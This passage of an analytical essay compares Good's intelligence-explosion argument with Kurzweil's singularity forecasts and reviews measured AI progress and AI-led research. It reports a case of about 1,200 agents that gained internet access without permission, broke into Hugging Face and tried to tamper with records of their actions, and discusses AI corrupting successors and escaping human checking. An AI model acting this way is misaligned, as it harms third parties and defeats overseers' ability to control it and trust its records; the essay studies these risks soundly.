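In 1962 Good worried that several such machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. Good was partly joking ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but the suggestion exposes a gap in the proviso, which doesn't specify whom the machine should obey, so two machines that were docile towards rival governments might carry on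 the rivalry.

By 1998 Good had changed his mind. That year he won the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award and wrote a short third-person biography of himself for the occasion. His friend and former assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes from it. Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, written during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

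The evidence for this reversal is one short document that most readers know only through Barrat, who shares its conclusion. But Barrat quotes Good's own text, which states his suspicion clearly. Good's reason was that a government that fears a rival will finish first has a motive to build the machine before anyone knows how to make it docile. He could reach this view without withdrawing any step of his argument, since in 1959 he had already mentioned extermination as a possible outcome. He had become much less hopeful that people would meet the condition for avoiding it.

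### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil has no equivalent of Good's proviso, because he doesn't expect AI to remain separate from people. In the 2005 book, he argues that AI is emerging from many projects and will become part of our infrastructure, and eventually of our bodies and brains, and that it will reflect human values "because it will be us". He also expects engineers to base its design on the human brain. For these reasons, he wrote in the 2001 essay that civilisation would remain human even when most of its intelligence was not biological.

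In the same essay, however, Kurzweil predicts that progress will become so fast that it will "literally get out of our control", and that people will lose the illusion that they have a hand "on the plug". He expects superhuman intelligences to look after unenhanced people well, using only a trivial part of their power. To those people, the intelligences will seem like "transcendent servants". People who declined to merge would therefore depend on the goodwill of minds they could not control. Good's hopes depended on the machine being docile, but Kurzweil simply predicts that the intelligences will serve people.

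Kurzweil took the dangers of technology seriously. Event organisers often paired him, as the optimist, with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to give up some dangerous lines of work. Kurzweil disagreed with that remedy but says he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the dangerous technologies were feasible.

In chapter 8 of the 2005 book, Kurzweil discusses the risks of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and strong AI. He describes detailed defences against nanobots, microscopic robots that might copy themselves without limit, such as designing them to need a code from a secure central server before each copy. He admits that such barriers work only because nanobots are unintelligent, and that a strong AI would easily get round them. "Inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI," he writes. He also cites Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can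 recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must get it right the first time.

Kurzweil mainly recommends an open free market in which technology advances in small steps that each have to win customers. He thinks secret government programmes would drive other work underground and make dangerous uses more likely. He also considers decentralised technologies generally safer. If one part of the internet fails, for instance, information takes another route. He hopes to influence future AI by promoting liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society that will build it. He concedes that this strategy is vague and "certainly not foolproof", but thinks no purely technical one can work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round the measures of a lesser one.

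Kurzweil is unusually frank about the weakness of his plan, but its parts also conflict. Markets correct mistakes after they are made. When customers find that a product is bad, they stop buying it and the manufacturer withdraws it. This can't work for an AI that nobody can recall, though it might work for the weaker systems that come first if their faults resemble those of the later ones.

Kurzweil draws some comfort from computer viruses, which have done far less damage than early warnings suggested, even though the software industry is almost unregulated. But people who write viruses are no cleverer than those who write the defences. Strong AI would be cleverer than its human opponents, so they would need other AIs to help them. Kurzweil raises this problem himself in an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter. When he says strong AI will protect people from malevolent nanotechnology,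 Ned Ludd adds, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil replies only, "Indeed."

### Two early critics

Bill Hibbard, who had written at length about how to make machine intelligence safe, called Kurzweil's book good but said it failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI (*Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, 2005). He found it puzzling that the section on dangers described scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. The complaint is fair, because Kurzweil proposes specific rules and defences for nanotechnology but gives only a few paragraphs of advice on AI.

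Hibbard answered the claim that AI "will be us" with the question "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to benefit first, and everyone else later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it. Without regulation, he thought, gaps in intelligence between people could grow wider than the present gap between people and their pets, while everyone kept their competitive instincts. He added that the same reasoning would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control those too. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's merger, because merging with an AI removes a person's reason to fear that it will turn against them but may give their neighbours more to fear.

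Hibbard also noticed that Kurzweil did not support openness for every dangerous technology. In October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy had argued in the New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

Hibbard thought Kurzweil's discussion of technical safeguards overlooked the possibility of designing a greater intelligence that did not want to get round them. This is close to Good's advice of 1959. Kurzweil's argument shows that people can't rely on confining something much cleverer than they are, but it has little bearing on a machine that does not want to escape. Hibbard expected that some people would build machines with other values anyway, and he wanted compliant AIs to detect and eliminate them. His proposal still requires somebody to discover how to give a machine the right values, which he accepted would be very difficult.

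J. Storrs Hall raised a different problem in *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (The Futurist, 2006). He admired Kurzweil's forecasts but thought that strong AI would arrive before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron. He wrote that Kurzweil "finesses" the issue of runaway AI by assuming that engineers will pattern machines on human brains and so build in human morals. Hall agreed that this would be prudent, but he thought a shortcut without that safeguard was all too likely. Corporations were already supporting their decisions with software that no manager understood, and he thought it would be a short step to a system that made better decisions than the managers did, at least for the corporation's profits.

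Hall was right about the shortcut, since today's most capable AI systems did not come from brain scans. These systems learn a great deal about what people value from human writing, and a defender of Kurzweil could reply that they absorb human values that way instead. But knowing what people value does not guarantee that they will act on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents computer-security tasks to complete in isolation from one another. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

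Copying a human brain would not have reliably made a machine safe either, because humans can be tyrants. Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to resemble a brain. He told the statistician David Banks in a 1996 interview that the 1965 paper grew out of his interest in the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and a book on the brain by the psychologist Donald Hebb. But Good didn't rely on this resemblance for safety, and later machines might not share it. Any human morals built into Kurzweil's first machine would likewise have to survive every revision of its source code.

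### How speed turns into risk

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists several reasons to fear recursive self-improvement. AI's abilities would probably speed up more than safeguards such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's response. Each new model could be a bigger jump from the last, so people would miss the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. The leading developer would pull further ahead of its rivals. And a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

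All of these dangers can arise without a finite-time singularity. If safety researchers need six months to find a hidden fault in a new system, the newest system by then will be about 1.4 times as capable as the one they tested if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, the fault may also have passed through several generations of systems. The same ratios apply to the gap between the leading developer and a rival six months behind.

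How far society falls behind depends partly on whether its defences are digital or physical. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace in largely digital fields such as computer security, because AI can speed up both. In biology, AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. Kurzweil similarly wrote in 2005 that defences against computer viruses had kept up much better than medicine had. He blamed regulation for slowing medicine down. Faster approval would help, but it wouldn't remove the delays in making and delivering vaccines.

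Chan and colleagues also explain how people could lose the ability to find faults. As AI systems take over more of the research, people get fewer opportunities to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. They could ask other AI systems to do the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable. Good's proviso then becomes a practical difficulty, because people who depend on machines to check whether machines are safe must already have at least one they can trust.

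The danger of a wider lead is less certain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether an intelligence explosion would give the leading country a decisive advantage over its rivals. An explosion would also make it more likely that no human group ended up in charge. If so, a country that raced for power might lose it to its own machines, which is roughly what Good had come to fear by 1998.

Rapid progress would also bring forward problems that have little to do with the aims of machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares them to the challenges of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were not about steam engines. Governments could have to make decisions about new weapons, disputes over outer space and how to govern a fast-changing world at about the same time. A perfectly obedient machine might give excellent advice on each, but parliaments and treaty negotiators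 would still need time to agree.

### Slow trends and fast loops

Both Good's argument and Kurzweil's imply danger. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened without an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed to start one.

A slow trend can also end with people losing control. In Hall's example, a company might let software set its prices, then choose its suppliers, then hire its staff, because each change raises profits. Twenty years later, the managers may be unable to run the company without the software or even explain its decisions. If most companies and governments do the same, people could lose most of their influence without any machine seizing it. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. *Against racing to AGI* includes it among the risks that get worse when AI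 develops quickly, but it can happen without an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil's market offers little protection against this, because every step in the example would win customers. Buyers judge each product by what it does for them, and nobody decides whether the combined result of their choices is acceptable. Kurzweil also expects the merged civilisation to give way eventually to an entirely nonbiological one, and says only that "it is to be hoped" that our values will remain influential in it.

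A fast loop could go well if the first machine was docile and could keep its successors docile. The machines could then do safety research as quickly as they did everything else. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety work, but still consider the risks serious enough to need urgent attention.

In the earlier example of twenty handovers, if each has a 95 per cent chance of preserving docility and nobody checks the results, the chance that all twenty succeed is 36 per cent, whether the series takes twenty weeks or two hundred years. If people use the time between rounds to catch and repair nine faults in every ten, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Slowness therefore helps only if people use the time to check, and speed would be much less dangerous if reliable checking could be equally fast.

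This is the argument for the restrictions Ord says governments or companies might adopt, such as close monitoring, limits on how much capability can increase each month, and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Kurzweil praised the ten-month moratorium on gene splicing in the 1970s, which gave biologists time to agree on safety rules, but he thought broad bans would prolong suffering and make the dangers worse.

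Limits of this kind are hard to keep while developers compete. One remedy is to combine the most advanced work in a single project, much as Good proposed with his United Nations machine. Kurzweil's preference for many independent developers would avoid putting so much power in one place, but each of them would still have a reason to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a single project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but give dangerous power to the people running it. Good's machine would have had the same problem, because its docility would have protected everyone else only if the people giving it orders could be trusted.

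## Readers who merged the two arguments and readers who separated them

Good's and Kurzweil's arguments lead to different forecasts and fears, so a writer who merges them may mistakenly support one man's claim with the other's evidence. The New Republic's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book does this in three ways.

### Good as Kurzweil's forerunner

The reviewer writes that in 1965 Good was already thinking ahead to an intelligence explosion "that Kurzweil would later name the Singularity". Kurzweil took the name from Vinge and, more importantly, used it for something different. The same review describes Kurzweil's Singularity as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, whereas in Good's explosion machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

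The reviewer illustrates Kurzweil's idea with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, comparing the Singularity to the psychedelic wormhole at the end of the film. HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew, represents AI as an outside threat. The comparison works well, but Good's argument fits HAL better than the wormhole, because his proviso is about whether a machine separate from people will obey them.

*Machines of Loving Grace* presents Good's loop as the way Kurzweil and other believers expect the Singularity to happen. Suppose people take thirty years to build the first AI that exceeds human intelligence, and would need sixty more to build a smarter one. The first AI might do that sixty years' work in a year, or even a few days. The book then introduces Good as someone who had the idea earlier. This account is fairer to Kurzweil than the review's, since he did write that machines would improve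 their own designs. But it obscures that he gets his dates from growth curves, which Good never used.

### Moore's law as evidence for and against

According to the review, computing power has multiplied 20 quadrillion times in eighty years, and Kurzweil concluded that this process was "racing toward" Good's explosion. That growth amounts to about 54 doublings, or one every eighteen months. Even if computing power passes an estimate of the brain's computing speed, that would not give anyone a program that designs better programs, or show that such a program's successors would keep improving.

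*Machines of Loving Grace* contains the opposite mistake, treating the end of a trend as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Its main objection to Kurzweil is that exponential trends always end, and one of its examples is the speed of travel. For thousands of years nobody could reliably go faster than a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets then raised the record until May 1969, when three astronauts returning from the Moon reached 24,816 miles per hour, a record that still stood when the book was written. The example is a good warning to anyone who extends a curve, but it has no bearing on Good's argument, which relies on machines that can design better machines, and rockets can't do that.

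Moore's law is a harder case because computers do help engineers design computers. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer on Intel's board, told the book's author that whether the law has ended depends on how it is defined. The cost of each transistor has recently risen, but the number in the most advanced systems still doubles roughly every two years. Rising costs weaken Kurzweil's argument because he measures what a fixed sum of money buys, but they weaken Good's only if they stop people from building the first ultraintelligent machine.

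Whether the end of Moore's law would prevent Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much computing power the machine needs. *Machines of Loving Grace* puts the fastest supercomputers at 10¹⁸ calculations per second, above the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil thought enough to match the brain's functions but below his upper estimate of 10¹⁹ for simulating a brain. The book also cites a 2008 study suggesting that the brain's computing power could be ten million times higher than that upper estimate, or 10²⁶. Reaching that figure would take about 27 more doublings, or over fifty years at one every two years. The end of Moore's law could prevent the explosion if the machine needs that much, but it would not affect Good's argument if 10¹⁶ is enough, because existing supercomputers already exceed that.

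The book does separate the two ideas at one point, where it says that more computing power does not necessarily bring proportionally more intelligence, so a new technology that saved Moore's law would not put the Singularity "back on schedule". This is right, but it weakens the book's use of Moore's law, because if intelligence doesn't depend simply on computing power, better software could raise it after hardware stops improving.

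### Whose date is 2045?

The New Republic's reviewer also writes that there was "no schedule until Kurzweil started writing about it", but Good had already given dates, first 1978 and then the end of the century.

Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, as it stood in March 2026, quotes Good and then says that Vinge popularised "the concept". It credits Kurzweil's 2005 book with spreading "the notion" more widely and "predicting singularity by 2045". A reader who has just met the idea through Good will naturally think that 2045 is the date of Good's explosion, though the article never says so.

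Kurzweil's date of 2045 doesn't fit Good's intelligence explosion, even if all of Kurzweil's forecasts are right. In his 2024 book, he expects self-improving AI in the 2030s and uses 2045 for when people will have expanded their minds millions of times over. Anyone preparing for an intelligence explosion in 2045 could therefore be ten years late.

Chalmers specifies that Good was predicting an ultraintelligent machine, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence, and Kurzweil human-level AI. Without these distinctions, their dates would look like competing forecasts of the same event.

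### Why people confuse them

Readers confuse the two arguments partly because of the word "singularity". Chalmers calls Good's "intelligence explosion" the core sense of the word, and in his 2012 reply to critics he treats the two terms as synonyms. Kurzweil uses "singularity" for a transformation of human life. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, different versions of the idea have stressed accelerating technology, self-improvement or the unknowability of greater minds, and people working on AI alignment no longer use the word much.

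The word "exponential" also causes confusion. In a report on a talk by Chalmers, The New Atlantis calls the self-improvement argument the "exponential growth claim", although Good gave no growth rate. Exponential growth also need not be explosive. In his series for Princeton CITP, Felten gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, where the balance grows exponentially but takes seventy years to double.

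Kurzweil's own writing partly explains why some readers merge the two arguments. He quoted Good at the head of a section and claimed that self-improving machines would follow his own formula, so these readers may have understood him correctly.

The two arguments also had a common venue in the Singularity Summit, which Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started at Stanford in 2006. It became the annual conference of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper after being invited to speak at the 2009 Summit. Kurzweil served on the Institute's board and was still a director in October 2010. He had probably left by 2011, when a commenter on *siai an examination*, a discussion of the Institute's finances, wrote that the board now consisted of Yudkowsky, the Institute's president Michael Vassar, and three recent donors.

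Kurzweil is also co-founder and chancellor of Singularity University, according to its *Ray Kurzweil*, which lists "Exponential Thinking" among his interests. The University taught people to think in exponential curves, while the Singularity Institute studied Good's loop. In December 2012 the University took over the Singularity Summit, and the Institute then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

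### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing its argument.

In September 2007 Yudkowsky published "Three Major Singularity Schools" on the Institute's blog. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim:

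| School and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | People expect about as much change as they have already seen, but technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. | The loop grows like a nuclear chain reaction and produces minds far more powerful than ours before it reaches physical limits. |
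| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. | Nobody can predict that future, because predicting a smarter mind requires being equally smart. |

Yudkowsky says the core claims support one another. He doesn't explain how, but the connections are easy to see. If technology speeds up, people will learn to improve intelligence sooner. Greater intelligence would then speed up technology further and make the future harder to imagine. These connections don't depend on a specific date or growth rate.

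The schools conflict when their claims become more specific. Forecasters can predict when things will happen after smarter machines arrive if change follows a smooth curve. But if those machines set off a chain reaction, progress leaves the curve, and Yudkowsky says it need not follow a smooth exponential afterwards.

The event horizon's strong claim conflicts with both, since it rules out any forecast. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. But a much weaker player could still predict that it would win. Good's claim that human intelligence would fall far behind is the same kind of prediction, because it gives the outcome without describing what the machines would do.

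The schools are better for sorting arguments than for sorting people, since one person can hold views from several. Kurzweil extends curves, but he also expects self-improving machines and thinks unenhanced people won't be able to follow what happens. Yudkowsky broadened Good's idea to include people who use brain-computer interfaces to design better ones, which is close to Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines. Yudkowsky objected less to people who held several of these views than to "Singularity paste", which blended the views so that nobody could tell which claim a writer was defending.

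### Extending Moore's law to 2099

Yudkowsky gives no figures for his example of extending Moore's law to 2099, but assumed figures can illustrate how large the error could be. If computers double in speed every two years and AI smarter than people arrives in 2045, the forecaster counts 27 more doublings by 2099 and predicts computers about 134 million times as fast as those of 2045.

Now suppose each doubling still takes two years of a designer's working time, as it did for human engineers, but the new designers think ten times as fast. Each doubling then takes about ten weeks, and all 27 take 5.4 years. The computers the forecaster expected in 2099 arrive in 2050.

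If the machines continued at that pace, they would complete 270 doublings by 2099, a factor of about 10⁸¹. No physical computer could improve that much, so they would reach some limit first. The forecast for 2099 could therefore be far too low, or too high if the limit is close, and would be right only by luck.

If factories and experiments set the pace instead, the forecaster would need a reason to think they happened to produce one doubling every two years. A believer in the event horizon would object that nobody knows whether the machines would want faster computers.

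### Arguments that don't need a trend

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set out a case for the explosion in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) without assuming that Moore's law would continue or that technological trends were exponential. Their case is harder to refute because it would hold even if Modis was right about S-curves. The tradeoff is that it lacks the precise dates that made Kurzweil's forecasts easy to remember.

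Chalmers starts one step before Good, by asking how an AI as intelligent as an average person would lead to one more intelligent than anybody. His answer depends on how people built the first AI. He calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that people will either build human-level AI by an extendible method or soon find such a method with that AI's help. He concludes that they will then extend the method to produce an AI more intelligent than any person.

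Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

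This is awkward for Kurzweil, who expected the software for AI to come from brain science. Chalmers accepts that copied brains could still help, because researchers could run them on faster hardware, modify them or use them to learn how thinking works. But better brain scans would not be enough to take AI past the human level, since it would be these later steps that did so.

Good's argument applies once a machine is more intelligent than its designers. Chalmers says the argument depends most on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is one way to supply Good's missing premise. If a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for those steps.

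Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs a capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. He suggests programming ability. The argument also needs some other ability that rises with this capacity and that people care about, such as skill at a particular kind of reasoning.

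A rising curve is better evidence for Good's explosion the more closely it tracks machines' ability to design better machines. The top speed of vehicles clearly isn't evidence, since speed doesn't help a vehicle design anything. Computing power is a mixed case, because faster computers help designers but don't replace them. A measure of how well AI systems do AI research would be much closer to what Good had in mind.

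Chalmers thought software was the biggest obstacle to AI, so he did not trust hardware trends to predict when it would arrive. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He could therefore take Good's argument seriously while rejecting Kurzweil's date.

Chalmers does borrow a little from accelerating change. He defends his step from human-level AI to something smarter partly by observing that better computing products always come along soon, and he notes that faster hardware could make the later steps quick. This is the mutual support that Yudkowsky described, and it doesn't weaken Chalmers's argument because he doesn't need either trend to follow a particular curve.

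### An explosion that has already begun

Some writers merge the two arguments on purpose. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler counts the progress civilisation is already making as part of the explosion. He thinks Good was wrong to make the explosion depend on an ultraintelligent machine. In his view, it needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and people and their machines already form one.

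Tyler's best evidence comes from engineering, where nobody could design a modern processor without computers. When he began programming, he wrote everything in machine code and spent much of his time saving memory. Software later took over most of that work, as well as detecting errors and reorganising code. He also extends Yudkowsky's point about brain-computer interfaces, arguing that keyboards, mice, eyes and hands have served as such interfaces for decades.

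An obvious objection is that individual people aren't getting more intelligent, so the designers aren't improving. Tyler replies that the designers are networks of people and machines, which do improve. This is a good reply, and it gives Kurzweil's broad feedback loop and Good's narrow one the same basic structure.

Tyler's claim that there will be no sudden speed-up when people stop taking part is weaker. He expects people to review the machines' code less and less often as they gain confidence in it. Suppose a round of improvement takes 90 days of work and 10 days of human review. If machines do the work a hundred times as fast, the round takes 10.9 days, nearly all of it review. Reviewing every second round cuts the average to 5.9 days, and reviewing one in ten cuts it to 1.9. The change is then gradual, as he expects. But if people review every round and then stop all at once, progress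 suddenly becomes about twelve times as fast.

Tyler traces the intelligence explosion back to the first brains. He quotes Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems doubled in size every fifteen million years, while the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Tyler uses these figures to show a continuous process, but like Kurzweil's comparison of mammal brains with computers, they show a huge jump in speed when engineers took over from natural selection. Another jump could follow when machines take over from engineers.

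In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accept that one could describe an explosion that has been going on for ages. They call this a "meaningful usage" of the term, but they reserve it for the stage Good described because they think that stage will be something new. In their account, the explosion starts when a well-qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory. The AI must understand its own design well enough to improve it, so one that could only run a household would not be enough. Until then there is just "growth as usual", limited by how fast and how deeply people can think.

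They also treat Kurzweil's trends as evidence about whether and when anyone can build such an AI, which is a separate question. This division is more useful because if all technological progress counts as the explosion, the term no longer distinguishes a world in which people limit the pace from one in which they don't. Tyler is right that the boundary may be blurred, but people can still measure how much of the work they do and how long the machines wait for them.

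Loosemore and Goertzel do not require the intelligence explosion to be fast. If AI took a century to go from human level to a thousand times that level, they would still call it an explosion of sorts, because people would have created minds that create greater minds. That is growth of only about 7 per cent a year, far slower than the growth in computing power that Kurzweil has measured.

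## What measured AI progress says about trend and feedback

If Kurzweil is right, AI progress will stay on a smooth curve as machines take over AI research, whereas if Good is right, it will speed up. We can measure how quickly AI systems are improving and how much of the research they do, and see whether they improve faster as their share grows.

Kurzweil's curve bends upwards, but his formula for computing raises the growth rate by less than 4 per cent in three years, which is too little to confuse the comparison. Spending is a bigger complication, because a company that buys three times as many chips will probably make faster progress even if its AI contributes nothing to the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth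 in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

A negative result would not yet refute Good, because his intelligence explosion starts only once a machine can design machines better than people can. But AI systems already do part of AI research, so if the feedback he described is beginning, there should be some sign of it.

### A forecast that came due in 2023

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, by around 2023. According to the research institute Epoch AI, each dollar companies spent on AI chips in early 2023 bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. At 8 bits per operation, $1,000 bought 7 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 1/140 of what Kurzweil expected. By the end of 2025, it bought 1.75 × 10¹⁴,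 about 1/57 of his figure.

"Calculation" is a loosely defined unit, but the 2023 figure is 18 times too low even if we count every bit as a separate calculation. Epoch's prices also leave out the rest of the computer, and its speeds are theoretical peaks, so a working machine would do worse. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.

Kurzweil's own figures lead to much the same result. Honigmann, who reviewed the 2024 book for the Spectator, says that a dollar bought around 12 million computations per second in 2005. The 11,200-fold improvement reported in the book would give about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ computations per second for $1,000, which is 75 times too few. Kurzweil's formula predicted a 220,000-fold improvement between 2005 and 2023. Yet he writes in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

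The predicted date would hold under a lower estimate of the brain's computing speed, because $1,000 has bought 10¹⁴ calculations per second since about 2024. But the forecast would then be right because of the new estimate, not the curve.

Epoch finds that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2036, thirteen years later than Kurzweil predicted. Slower growth also makes Kurzweil's dates more sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power, since a thousandfold error would shift them by seventeen years instead of ten.

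Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as companies switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Longer comparisons don't support the idea that Kurzweil's yearly doubling has returned, as the second half alone might suggest. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, which also works out at one doubling every 1.7 years. In an older study, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 2.3 years for graphics chips doing 16-bit operations. Neither figure suggests that the doubling time has fallen below one year, as Kurzweil's formula requires.

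AI companies made up for the shortfall by spending more. In Epoch's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold, from under $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose two and a half times. Companies were therefore buying about forty times as much computing power each quarter, mostly because they were spending more. Kurzweil did say that success attracts resources, but he forecast how much computing power a fixed sum would buy.

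Few AI companies need brain-scale computing to cost only $1,000. The 2024 book mentions a Google machine that could perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023, more than even Kurzweil's upper estimate for simulating a brain. Slower growth in computing per dollar may also affect his date of 2045 less than his date for the $1,000 brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for 2045 from how much computing $1,000 will buy in the early 2030s, which he put at 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and how much the world spends on computing each year. At Epoch's rate, $1,000 will buy that much computing about ten years later than he predicted, but faster growth in spending could make up the difference.

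### Two measures of capability

Chip prices are a poor guide to what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). It found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

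METR's test has since become too easy. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The measure therefore stopped working in the year when machines began to do a large share of the research, which is when it would be most useful for testing the two arguments.

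The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. Epoch combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale to compare models evaluated on different tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculated that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen at a steady rate of roughly 14 to 16 points a year.

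The speed-up in 2024 came too early to support Good's argument. At Anthropic, people still wrote more than 95 per cent of the code at the start of 2025. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time were not clearly above zero, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and one influential study found that AI slowed them down. More computing power and new training methods are more likely causes of the speed-up.

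After that, AI took over much of the programming, and the index kept rising at about the same rate. So far this fits Kurzweil's argument better than Good's. But the shape of the curve depends on the scale, as it does with Felten's chess ratings.

### How much of the research machines do

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote its code by hand until 2023. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, programs that write and edit whole files on their own. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025. Each engineer also adds about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

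Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. An agent can write longer programs than a person would have, and researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, estimating that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is much closer to what Good had in mind, since leading a project involves deciding what to do. But the company rated its own work using its own models, so an outsider can't tell whether the projects Claude leads account for 26 per cent of the progress.

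OpenAI has released figures on how much its median researcher spends on coding agents. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a chart in which this spending rose from close to zero in February 2026 to around $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. People seldom spend that much on something useless, but the chart doesn't measure how much AI research OpenAI gets for the money.

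The most direct test of design ability compares AI's research decisions with people's. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at such decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Its lead over people is far smaller than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires, and these decisions are only one part of research.

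The share of work that AI does has therefore risen very quickly, but this has had a much smaller effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, finds no sustained doubling of that pace due to AI. A 50 per cent speed-up would be consistent with that finding, and would still matter a great deal if it contributed to the next model.

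### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues share Thorstad's doubt that an explosion would follow automatically, and they estimate how strong the loop is by multiplying three numbers:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient if developers need less computing power to train a model of the same ability. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
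2. The effect of efficiency on capability. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm.
3. The effect of capability on research effort, which is the proportion by which each extra index point raises it. Nobody has measured this well.

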